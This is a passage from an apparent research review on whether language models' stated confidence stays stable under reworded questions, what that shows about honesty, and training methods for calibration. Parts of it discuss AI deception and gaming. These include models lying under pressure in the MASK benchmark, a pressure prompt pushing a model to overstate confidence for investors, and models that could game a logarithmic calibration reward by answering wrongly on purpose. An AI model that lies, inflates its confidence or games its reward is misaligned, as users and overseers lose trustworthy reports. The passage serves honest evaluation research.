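Blandfort and Pawar found that models' predictions about themselves correlated 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The predictions were consistent when the researchers asked again, so noise doesn't explain the result. Llama-3.3-70B made the same prediction for every subject, that it would never give in to objections. The models seem to have described AI assistants in general, with a bias in their own favour. On evaluations where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, they predicted rates 15 points lower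 for themselves than for a generic agent.

This is only indirect evidence about confidence. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a rate of behaviour across many situations isn't present in any single run of the model, whereas a model could form its confidence in an answer while producing it. A confidence report is therefore more likely to reflect something internal than a report of such a rate. Their comparison with other models is still a useful control for testers who treat stable confidence as a sign of self-knowledge.

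### Errors that persist and errors that vary

The meaning of unstable confidence also depends on whether the model knows the answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and other short factual questions, with 30 paraphrases per question. The paper calls a wrong answer a "semantic illusion" if some paraphrase, instruction or decoding setting drew out the right one, and a "confabulation" if none did and the model never expressed doubt.

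| Instructions | Some rewording corrects the error | Error persists, no doubt expressed | Error persists, doubt expressed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only the answer | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Also include "If uncertain, say: I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Most of the errors varied with the wording, so the models had no settled answer to those questions. A shift in stated confidence on those questions may accurately reflect this. If an error persists across all wordings, the model may have a settled false belief, and a steady stated confidence of 95% could then be honest.

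The second row suggests that models can have more doubt than they state. When one added instruction invited them to express uncertainty, they did so on most of the questions they had persistently answered wrong with confidence. However, a single "I don't know" under any wording was enough to move a question into the last column, and the table doesn't show how often the models said it about questions they could answer.

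The test for a correctable error is also lenient. On the typical question with such an error, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly, and Llama 13%. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly on each try would have a 79% chance of getting at least one right answer in 30 independent tries. A tester should therefore look for several right answers before concluding that a model knows the answer. About ten paraphrases are enough to sort the errors, since the labels from ten agreed closely with those from all 30.

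The paper also compares ways of detecting different types of error. Methods based on the model's words were best at catching errors where it expressed doubt and worst at catching confabulations. Among the uncertainty signals, internal states were best at catching confabulations. This is consistent with a model whose internal states carry some trace of uncertainty that its answers don't express.

### Three checks

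The tester calculates the AUROC separately for each wording to see whether confidence predicts correctness, then compares how the wordings rank the answers. Suppose a model gives four answers 95%, 80%, 70% and 40% under one wording and 85%, 65%, 55% and 20% under another. Every number changes but the order stays the same, which suggests a distorted report. If the second set were 60%, 90%, 45% and 85%, the two rankings would have little in common. Xia and colleagues found that larger models' confidence agreed more closely across differently worded requests.

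Confidence ratings that vary more when repeated may also be less informative about whether an answer is correct. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), using a Claude model's stated confidence to help predict correctness raised AUROC by 0.112 on MMLU-Pro, where repeated ratings had a standard deviation of 0.021. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the standard deviation was 0.127 and AUROC rose by only 0.006.

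A good AUROC may just mean that the model's confidence tracks how hard the questions are. To check this, the tester can ask another model of similar ability to rate its confidence in the same answers. If the second model's ratings predict the first model's mistakes equally well, the first model's ratings aren't evidence of self-knowledge.

**Does confidence predict abstention?** This check needs only the model's text. In a fresh conversation, the tester gives the model the option to decline and sees whether it declines more often on questions where its stated confidence was low. Hard questions can cause both low confidence and declining, so comparing wordings of the same question is more informative. If confidence falls from 90% to 65% under a new wording and the model also declines more often, its internal state probably changed. If it declines equally often under both wordings, the problem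 is more likely in how the model reports its confidence. The offer to abstain must keep the same wording throughout, because paraphrasing it had a large effect on Gemma.

With an open model, the tester can check whether internal measures of confidence stay the same when rewording changes the stated number. To do this, the tester trains a probe under one wording and applies it under the others, always to the same answer. The tester should take the reading right after the answer and before asking for confidence, because asking can change the model's internal state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) found this effect in *Don't Ask*, using probes for states such as happiness and interest in eight open models. Asking for a rating shifted the probes' scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the last response shifted them just as much. The ratings matched the state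 after the rating request much better than the state before it.

The tester has to reword the question itself for this check. If only a later request changes, the model's internal state before that request is necessarily identical, so its stability proves nothing. Kim and Kang showed that token probabilities depend heavily on the text before the answer, so they are a poor substitute for a probe unless the form of the answer stays fixed. For closed models, confidence estimated by repeated sampling is the closest available measure, but it needs enough samples to distinguish a real shift from chance.

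The result may differ from question to question, as it did when Mahaut and colleagues applied a probe to paraphrased facts. A tester should therefore report the share of questions on which the internal measure stayed stable under rewording, because an average could hide this variation.

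## What a pass or a fail says about honesty

Honesty depends on whether a model's statements match what it believes, but a rewording test only compares the statements with each other. So a model can pass while misreporting its confidence, or fail while reporting it faithfully. How much a result matters depends on the standard of honesty used and what else the tester knows about the model.

### Three standards of honesty

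The least demanding standard of honesty is not to assert what one believes to be false. Ren and colleagues used it for the MASK benchmark in March 2025. A stricter standard is to express as much uncertainty as one has. Calibrated honesty also requires one's confidence to match how often one is right.

These standards can require different numbers. Suppose a model's internal state amounts to 60% confidence that the Suez Canal opened in 1869, but the model is right 80% of the time when it is in that state. It can answer "1869" without lying. It should say 60% to report its own uncertainty, but 80% to be calibrated. It can do both only if its internal confidence becomes more accurate.

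*Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude to have calibrated uncertainty based on evidence, and writes that Claude "avoids conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". This rules out understating confidence as well as overstating it. A model that said 50% about everything to avoid being caught in an inconsistency would break the rule, even if its answers never changed. The honesty norms cover only sincere, first-person assertions, so a tester shouldn't include a rewording such as "Answer as an overconfident quiz host".

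In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks models to be forthright about their confidence and counts "intentionally untrue statements" as lies. It also includes a rule close to the rewording test, which is that on objective questions, the factual aspects of a response "should not differ based on how the user's question is phrased". OpenAI lists this rule under sycophancy, separately from lying. It's debatable whether a stated probability is a "factual aspect", but a user who reads 65% instead of 90% learns something different.

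OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a later update to the document, in August 2026, that clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

The rules against lying and sycophancy in the October 2025 Model Spec are defaults that a company building on the model can override with explicit instructions, so a tester should record any such instructions. The rules are also aims. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the document as partly a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly".

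A model that gives 90% confidence under one wording and 65% under another doesn't necessarily violate any of the three standards. It gives the same date both times, so it hasn't asserted a date it believes false. If its internal confidence changed with the wording, both numbers may be accurate reports of it. The model can also be perfectly calibrated under each wording, as the earlier example of 100 questions showed. OpenAI's rule about phrasing is the only rule discussed here that such a shift could violate by itself.

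### How MASK uses consistency

MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own belief. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model a prompt that puts it under pressure to make a false statement, for example in a press release.
2. Ask about the same fact three times without pressure. For yes-or-no claims, ask two further questions about related details.
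3. Have another language model work out which claim each response makes.
4. If the neutral answers agree, compare them with the statement made under pressure, and count a contradiction as a lie.

Ren and colleagues record "no belief" if a model's neutral answers disagree or if it doesn't know the answer. They don't count a lie in these cases, whatever the model said under pressure, because they take lying to mean contradicting a belief.

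The rewording test serves roughly the same purpose as the consistency check in MASK. If a model passes, the tester has a stated confidence to compare with the model's later statements, but hasn't yet made that comparison. A model that fails has no single confidence to compare, though it may still have a belief about the fact itself. If it answers "1869" every time, with 90%, 80% and 65% confidence, it consistently believes that the canal opened in 1869. But it lacks a settled degree of confidence, and its most honest report might be "somewhere between 65% and 90%".

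A benchmark's ranking of models can depend heavily on how it counts inconsistent answers. Of all the models in MASK, Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest rates of both lies (13.1%) and explicitly honest answers (13.9%). In the other 73% of cases it evaded the question, refused or showed no consistent belief. The honesty score is 100% minus the rate of lies, so this small model came first with 86.9%, although it was accurate on only 23% of the examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied more often (26.6%) but was explicitly honest far more often (47.6%).

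Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which gave them more opportunities to lie. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases where a model had no belief, models trained with more computing power still lied more, but the trend was weaker. A test of confidence would be clearer if it reported the share of questions where the model kept to its settled confidence, the share where it contradicted that confidence, and the share where it had no settled confidence.

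MASK also gives a model a motive to deceive, which a neutral rewording, such as changing "In which year did it open?" to "It opened in what year?", does not. The researchers wrote the pressure prompts so that a false statement could plausibly deceive someone, though they didn't check for intent in each response. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards, without the pressure, whether it had lied, its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

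A tester could give the model a motive to overstate its confidence. For example, under three neutral wordings, a model might give 60%, 62% and 64% confidence that the Suez Canal opened in 1869. The tester then asks, "I need to tell our investors we're certain. How sure are you that it was 1869?" The investors' wishes aren't evidence about the canal, so if the model now says 95%, it has overstated its settled confidence by about 33 points. But if its neutral answers had been 90%, 80% and 65%, the 95% could be just another effect of wording, which would make this kind of dishonesty harder to detect.

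The tester has to repeat the pressured question too. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the model as lying if it lied at least once, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's lying rate rose from 26.6% to 42.1%. The pressure also must not add evidence. MASK leaves out prompts that claim new research supports a falsehood, because such a claim could reasonably change a model's belief.

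### When a model can be said to have a belief

MASK infers beliefs from what a model writes. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* for looking inside the model instead. Researchers can give people a reason to be honest by paying them for accurate probabilities. A language model can't receive the money, and the offer may not motivate it. But researchers can read and alter a model's internal state, which they can't easily do with a person.

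Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | What the rewording test contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer | Nothing without an answer key |
| Coherence | It is logically consistent, stays the same when a sentence is rephrased, and extends to combinations such as "A and B" | A check of rephrasing, on stated confidence only |
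| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works across different subjects | Nothing directly; testing several subjects shows only whether the reports are equally stable |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing its output | Nothing, unless the tester also checks decisions such as whether to abstain |

The test therefore covers part of one condition, coherence. Asking about rival answers covers a little more of it, because the probabilities of 1869 and 1859 can't add up to more than 100%. Even then, the tester is checking the model's statements, while the four conditions apply to its internal representations.

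Herrmann and Levinstein also explain why coherence isn't enough, even though a tester can check it without knowing the truth. For instance, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should add up to 100%. But many properties other than truth are just as coherent. A representation of what most Westerners believe would also stay the same under rephrasing. A model's stated confidence could be a stable estimate of how sure a typical expert would be, and reveal nothing about the model's own uncertainty.

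Accuracy isn't enough either. In earlier work, the two philosophers re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to identify true statements. On common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had learned something that coincided with truth on the original sentences. A tester who uses a probe as the standard for honest confidence should test the probe on reworded sentences. Otherwise, a change in its readings might come from a fault in the probe rather than a change in the model's confidence.

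A model can also behave as if it has stable priorities but report them poorly. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, gave four models, including GPT-5-mini, choices between two drugs, policies or pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as safety and effectiveness. The researchers used each model's past choices to estimate how much weight it gave to each attribute. These weights predicted 80.4% of its new choices. But the attribute the model named as most important matched the one with the largest estimated influence only 61.0% of the time.

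Some of that gap comes from errors in the estimated weights. When the weights predicted the wrong option, they also implied a reason for choosing it that the model was unlikely to name. If the model never named that reason, the match on correctly predicted choices was 0.610 / 0.804, or about 76%. The models' reports were better than the headline figure suggests, though still far from complete. Reports of confidence may be more or less accurate than these reports of reasons.

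Once a model's reports are consistent, researchers can look for better evidence of whether they are honest. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked eight open models whether they were sentient, using about 50 questions in plain and negated forms, and the models consistently denied it. To test whether the models internally represented these denials as true, the researchers trained classifiers on the models' internal states, using questions with known answers. In some of the training data, they told the model to answer "Yes" or "No" regardless of the truth, so that a classifier couldn't succeed just by predicting the model's reply. The classifiers gave no clear evidence that the denials were untruthful.

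The same method could work for confidence. A tester could instruct a model to report 95% every time, train a probe to predict whether the model's answers are right, and then compare the probe's predictions with the confidence the model reports without that instruction. A match would be better evidence of honesty than stability alone, but that evidence would still depend on the probe detecting something the model uses.

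### Four combinations of stability and calibration

The table gives an invented example of each combination. All four models answer 70% of a large set of similar questions correctly and give the same answers under both wordings.

| Result | Confidence, wording A | Confidence, wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and calibrated | 70% | 70% |
| Stable and wrong | 95% | 95% |
| Unstable but calibrated on average | 90% | 50% |
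| Unstable and miscalibrated | 95% | 80% |

A **stable and calibrated** result is best for a user, who can rely on the stated confidence however the question is worded. An honest model with accurate self-knowledge would produce this result, but so could a model that states its usual success rate on this kind of question without consulting its uncertainty about the particular answer. As with the constant estimator described earlier, a tester needs to check that the number differs between good and bad answers.

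A **stable and wrong** result can come from two different models, both of which state 95% confidence under every wording but are right only 70% of the time. The first has an internal confidence of 95%, so it is overconfident but honest. The second has an internal confidence of 70% and misreports its uncertainty on every question, yet it still passes the rewording test. An answer key can't distinguish the two, because their stated confidence and accuracy are the same. Even the question about investors might not expose the second model, because it already states 95% without any pressure.

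The two models may still behave differently, though. If a tester lets both models decline any question on which they are less than 80% sure, the honest one should answer and the misreporting one should decline, provided it acts on its internal confidence. Checks on decisions and internal states therefore add more than further rewordings.

Calling a model "unstable but calibrated on average" is misleading. The model in the table has an average confidence of 70%, which equals its accuracy, but when its stated confidence is 90%, it is right only 70% of the time. Its errors cancel out only in the average, which doesn't help a user who sees one number.

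The Brier score shows the cost. If confidence varies with wording but the chance of being right stays at p, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (average confidence − p)² + variance of confidence across wordings

A steady 70% scores 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For the model that alternates between 90% and 50%, the variance adds 0.2² = 0.04, which raises the score to 0.25, the same as always saying 50%. Averaging its confidence over the two wordings would bring the score back to 0.21. The model may be reporting an internal confidence that really changes, or distorting a steady one, and its good average doesn't show which.

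**Unstable and miscalibrated** is the worst result for a user, since both stated confidences are too high and they disagree. A model that has no settled view of a question and tends to overrate itself would produce this result even if it reported its state accurately each time. The tester therefore has to separate the possible causes of the instability before drawing a conclusion about honesty.

### How far a result changes the odds

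Suppose that 10% of models misreport, meaning that their stated confidence regularly differs from their internal confidence, whether or not they intend to deceive. Suppose also that the rewording test finds instability in 50% of those models and in 40% of the rest. These rates are invented. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Unstable | Stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreports | 50 | 50 | 100 |
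| Doesn't misreport | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

Of the 410 unstable models, 50 misreport, so an unstable result raises the probability of misreporting from 10% to about 12%. A stable result lowers it only to about 8.5% (50 of 590). Neither result should change a tester's mind much, because instability is almost as common among models that don't misreport as among those that do.

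The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two rates, here 50% / 40% = 1.25. Multiplying the odds of misreporting by this ratio gives the new odds:

(10 / 90) × 1.25 ≈ 0.139, or about 12%

A tester can't make up for a weak likelihood ratio by running more rewordings. If a model is unstable on one set of questions, it will probably be unstable on the next, so the repeated result adds little. Treating ten such results as independent would multiply the odds by 1.25 ten times and give a probability of 51%, which is much too high.

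The ratio could be below 1. If most misreporting models say 95% regardless of what they are asked, only 20% of them might give unstable answers, compared with 40% of other models. An unstable result would then lower the probability of misreporting to 5%, and a stable one would raise it to 13%. This is a realistic possibility because models' stated confidence often clusters near the top of the scale. Nobody has measured the two rates, so a tester doesn't know whether an unstable result raises or lowers the probability of misreporting.

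Other evidence could raise the probability much more. The next table starts from the 12% calculated after the unstable result and adds one finding at a time, again with invented rates.

| Further finding | Rate if the model misreports | Rate if it doesn't | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence moves with the wording, but the order of the answers stays the same | 60% | 30% | 22% |
| An internal measure stays steady while stated confidence moves | 60% | 15% | 36% |
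| Stated confidence rises when a high number would please someone, with no new evidence | 50% | 5% | 58% |

The last finding is the most useful in this example because few models that report faithfully would produce it. If a tester made both of the last two findings and they were independent, the probability would rise to 85%. The tester shouldn't treat the first two findings as independent, because a steady internal signal would tend to produce both.

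Even at 85%, the tester would conclude only that the model misreports its confidence. To call this lying, the tester would also need evidence that the model meant someone to believe the false number. A rise under pressure is some evidence of this intent, but it could also be a habit left over from training.

### The case for the test and the case against it

The best argument for the test is that a failure is informative even when nobody knows the right answer. If two stated confidences differ by more than the noise floor, they can't both be the model's probability for the same claim on the same evidence, whatever happens inside the model. A tester can therefore use the test on forecasts, open scientific questions and closed models that return only text. The test also shows when stated confidence depends on wording, which an average calibration score can hide. A company that sends uncertain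 answers to human checkers needs to know this whether or not the model is honest.

The best argument against this test is that it compares a model's reports with each other, while honesty depends on whether a report matches the model's internal state. The test can therefore pass a model that always overstates its confidence by 25 points and fail one that accurately reports confidence that changes with the wording. The easiest way for a model to pass is to give the same number every time, which can also hide its uncertainty.

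The objection shows that the test shouldn't be used to measure honesty, but it can still be used to check a specific claim. If a developer claims that a model's stated confidence faithfully reports one settled degree of uncertainty, a clear failure refutes that claim for the questions tested. It doesn't support the stronger accusation that the model is dishonest. If the model passes, the developer's claim may still be true, and the tester then has to compare the stated number with the model's decisions, its behaviour under pressure or its internal state.

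## Training a model to keep its confidence stable

A developer whose model fails the rewording test can retrain it, or leave it unchanged and combine the confidence numbers it states under several wordings. Most training methods aim at calibration or consistent answers, and could make confidence steadier only as a side effect. None of the methods below trains a model's stated confidence to agree across wordings of a question and then tests it on new wordings. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, from July 2026, training directly against two related faults is unexplored. One of these faults is stating higher confidence on a two-step question than on its easier second step alone.

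### Rewarding calibrated confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions and gets a reward for each response, and the training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. A common reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as an answer the model knew, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its reward.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If q is the stated confidence, and "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

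reward = correct − (q − correct)²

A right answer at 90% earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability. With p = 0.8, stating 80% gives an average reward of 0.64, and stating 95% gives about 0.62. The highest possible average reward, p², also rises with p, so the model gets the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

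Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers depend on facts from more than one paragraph. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The last three columns of the table are averages over six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC | ECE |
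|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, it roughly halved the untrained model's error, while the ordinary correctness reward increased it.

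A few months earlier, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, had used a logarithmic reward of log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The expected reward is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only when q = p, so the expected reward also peaks at the true probability. They trained Llama-3-8B on trivia questions and had it state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Before training, the model had an ECE of 0.346 and an AUROC of 0.586. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, later used the same reward to train the similar Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. On trivia questions, the trained model had an ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.800.

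Bani-Harouni and colleagues treated each answer as fixed and trained only the confidence that followed it. If the model also controlled its answers, it could earn a higher logarithmic reward by answering wrongly on purpose. When its best answer has a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward is at most log 0.5, or −0.69, while a deliberately wrong answer with nearly 0% confidence earns almost zero. Adding 1 point for a right answer raises the expected reward for the honest attempt only to −0.19. RLCR doesn't have this problem, because an honest attempt with probability p of being right earns p² on average, and a deliberately wrong answer earns at most zero.

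Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which rewards are safe from this kind of gaming and showed that models game unsafe ones on realistic question sets. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty in RLCR would make it unsafe. They also showed that safe rewards can favour overconfidence or underconfidence, although RLCR penalises both equally. Another safe reward gives q, the stated confidence, for a right answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. If the true probability is 80%, stating 90% lowers the expected reward by 0.039 and stating 70% lowers it by 0.019, so a model that can't find the exact figure does better to understate its confidence. In tests on two versions of HotpotQA and two sets of mathematics problems, the trained models tended to err in the predicted direction.

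These rewards each score one response at a time, so none compares a model's confidence in 1869 across two wordings of the question. If a model is right 80% of the time on plainly worded questions and 60% of the time on convoluted ones, it gets the most reward by stating 80% confidence on the first kind and 60% on the second.

Even where accuracy is the same under both wordings, removing a gap in stated confidence adds little reward. Suppose an answer has an 80% chance of being right, and the model states 90% under one wording and 70% under the other. Each statement lowers the expected RLCR reward by only 0.01, whereas a right answer stated at 80% earns 1.60 more than a wrong one. A perfectly trained model would state 80% both times, but real training is imperfect, and a training set with one wording per question gives the model no practice at matching its confidence across wordings. A coarse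 scale adds to the problem. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model with an 85% chance of being right earns almost the same logarithmic reward for 8 as for 9, so the reward does little to make it choose the same one each time.

The evidence on stability comes from repeating a prompt, which measures the noise floor. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR reduced the variation in stated confidence among chains of reasoning that reached the same answer. But when Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with RLCR and sampled eight responses to one question, three gave the correct answer, each with a different confidence score. They saw wide variation of this kind across 1,000 questions. They trained the model with supporting paragraphs but tested it without any, so its confidence may have been less stable than in its intended use.

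Later work has changed how this training starts and what it rewards. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that supervised training before RLCR improved calibration and ranking in Qwen3-8B with all three random seeds. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards calculated over several questions, and reports that removing the Brier term then made little difference or helped. Neither change rewards a model for stating the same confidence when a question is reworded.

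### Learning from agreement among samples

A model's sampled confidence is often more informative than its stated confidence, but it takes many requests. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes a way to train a model to predict it in one step. The method, called EliCal, has two stages:

1. For each of about 560,000 questions, the researchers took the model's most likely answer and 20 sampled ones, and calculated the share of samples that agreed with it in meaning. They trained the model to predict this share from the question alone. This stage needs no answer key.
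2. They continued the training on 1,000 questions with answers marked right or wrong, so that the prediction would match accuracy.

The table shows the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B on the five question sets used in training and on five others.

| Method | Training sets | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.672 | 0.671 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| Stage 1 only | 0.712 | 0.697 |
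| Stage 2 only (1,000 marked questions) | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| EliCal, both stages | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Stage 2 only (about 560,000 marked questions) | 0.862 | 0.858 |

Stage 1 alone nearly matched the sampling it imitated. With both stages, 1,000 marked questions worked almost as well as 560,000. In Stage 1, two samples per question worked about as well as 20, presumably because errors in individual shares average out over many questions.

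EliCal doesn't change what the model tells the user. Its prediction is a number that a small component attached to the model's last layer produces before the model has written an answer. Like the P(IK) classifier that Xia and colleagues tested, it therefore can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same question. The training target doesn't favour stability either. Sampled confidence changes when the question is reworded, and a component trained to imitate it may learn to do the same. A developer could avoid this by pooling samples from several wordings and using the pooled share as the target for all of them. The training data included more than 130,000 questions built from the sentence patterns of Elazar and colleagues, which express one fact in several ways. But the measures in the study (AUROC, ECE and the accuracy of a yes-or-no prediction) don't compare one wording with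 another.

Yu and colleagues instead trained the model's answers so that agreement among them becomes a better sign of accuracy. Their method samples eight answers to each question. A right answer earns the share of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong answer earns the share that disagree with it. The method multiplies this agreement reward by a weight and adds 1 point if the answer is right. In this invented example, the weight is 0.8, its value at the start of training.

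| Answer | Samples | Others that agree | Agreement reward | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 (right) | 5 | 4 of 7 | 0.57 | 1.46 |
| 1859 | 2 | 1 of 7 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 1871 | 1 | 0 of 7 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A model scores higher when its right answers match each other and its wrong answers differ. The score must also include a point for being right. When the researchers left that point out, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3%, because a model can then score well by giving a different wrong answer every time.

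They calculated confidence from the entropy of 16 sampled answers, both before and after training. The figures are averages over four question sets.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.173 | 0.108 | 0.747 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.259 | 0.111 | 0.788 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.805 |

These clear improvements also appeared with four other ways of turning samples into a confidence score. The comparison with RLCR, which had an average AUROC of only 0.68 to 0.70, is less fair because RLCR's stated confidence applied to a single answer. For the sampling methods, a question counted as right if at least half of its 16 answers were right, which requires considerable agreement.

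The reward can also discourage the only right answer to a hard question. Its agreement weight rises to 1.2 by the end of training, so if only one of eight answers is right and the other seven are all different, the right one earns 1.0 and each wrong one earns 1.2. This may partly explain why Llama reached 27% accuracy on HotpotQA, compared with 31% when trained on correctness alone, although the average difference across question sets was at most two points.

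"Semantic" in the title refers to the meaning of answers. The method treats "1869" and "It opened in 1869" as the same answer, but it samples all its answers from one wording of the question. It also doesn't train the model's stated confidence, so it could help a company decide which answers to check without making the model's own reports more honest.

Any method that learns from agreement without an answer key will also learn the model's consistent mistakes, like those Meyer and colleagues found. In their tests, a fixed mixture of sampled and stated confidence was not reliably better than stated confidence alone.

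### Training for the same response to every wording

Consistency training aims at stability more directly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines it as any training that makes a model's outputs or internal states more alike across related prompts, without supplying the right output. The best-known version is bias-augmented consistency training, which Chua and colleagues introduced in 2024 to reduce sycophancy. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes the procedure:

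1. Ask a question in a clean form and save the model's response.
2. Add something that should make no difference, such as a user's unsupported opinion.
3. Train the model to give the saved response to the altered prompt.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares this method with one that trains the model's internal state to match the state it has after the clean prompt. The two methods reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Because the saved responses come from the model being trained, developers can generate new ones whenever the model changes.

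Applied to confidence, the method would save an answer such as "1869, 80%" and train the model to repeat it under every neutral rewording. That is sensible, but the same target would be a poor choice for loaded rewordings. If the added text comes from a historian of the canal who names 1859, the model's confidence in 1869 should fall, but the training would teach the model to leave it at 80%.

The confidence saved from the clean wording may also be wrong. A model that states 95% confidence in everything under that wording would learn to state 95% under the others too, so it would pass the rewording test more easily without being any better calibrated. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* warns more generally that this kind of training can reinforce faults a model already has.

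Several methods reward a model for giving similar answers to paraphrased prompts. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes one that uses no answer key. On questions from Natural Questions, 59.3% of the trained system's answers were consistent in content and 59.0% were accurate according to a judge model, compared with 47.5% and 52.0% for a system rewarded for overlap with the reference answer. But the system rewarded for overlap scored higher on a word-overlap measure of accuracy, at 37.4% against 23.5%. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) similarly rewards a model for answering consistently when the answer options are reordered, which raised Llama-3.1-8B's consistency on one benchmark from 80.6% to 83.1%.

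Rewards for similar text may miss differences in confidence. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes rewarding responses that contain equal amounts of information, measured by entropy, but "1869, 90%" and "1859, 65%" could contain about the same amount. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) penalizes differences between a model's token probabilities under every pair of wordings. It averages the probabilities over the whole response, so in a long answer a change in the one or two tokens that express confidence would barely affect the penalty.

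The closest test of training a model to keep its probabilities stable used guard models, which rate whether a chatbot's response is safe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, describe a guard model that rated "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" 98% likely to be safe and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 41%. They paraphrased responses, chose one target score for each set of paraphrases, and trained six open guard models to give every paraphrase in the set that score. They measured how often at least one paraphrase moved a response across the 50% line. Averaged over responses with low, middling and high scores, this rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for LLaMA Guard and from 27.9% to 9.1% for Granite Guardian, both in their 8-billion-parameter versions.

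The choice of target made a large difference. Using the paraphrases' average score usually produced the fewest label changes, but it did so by pushing scores up until the models called nearly everything safe, and accuracy fell slightly. Pinneri and Louizos got better results from a target that stays near the main cluster of scores and leans towards caution. It raised accuracy for five of the six models.

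They also found that training for consistency reduced ECE by up to 40%, and argue that calibration and consistency improve each other. The evidence that calibration improves consistency is weak. They report that temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, cut label changes among one model's middling scores from 50% to 3%. But temperature scaling never moves a score across the 50% line, so it can't have prevented any label changes and must have altered which responses counted as middling.

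Paraphrase quality is another concern. The study used a small language model to check whether each pair had the same meaning. In a check against human ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning, although a stricter filter raised that share. The study's examples include "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" and "They should go back to their own country", which a moderator could reasonably rate differently. Training a model to treat such pairs as equivalent teaches it to ignore real differences in meaning.

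### The cost of penalising disagreement

A developer could also add a penalty for disagreement to a calibration reward. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time under wording A and 60% of the time under wording B, and states confidences a and b. Leaving out terms the model can't change, the training minimises

(a − 0.8)² + (b − 0.6)² + w(a − b)²

where w is the weight of the penalty. Setting the slopes to zero shows that a + b stays at 1.4, while the gap between them shrinks to 0.2 / (1 + 2w).

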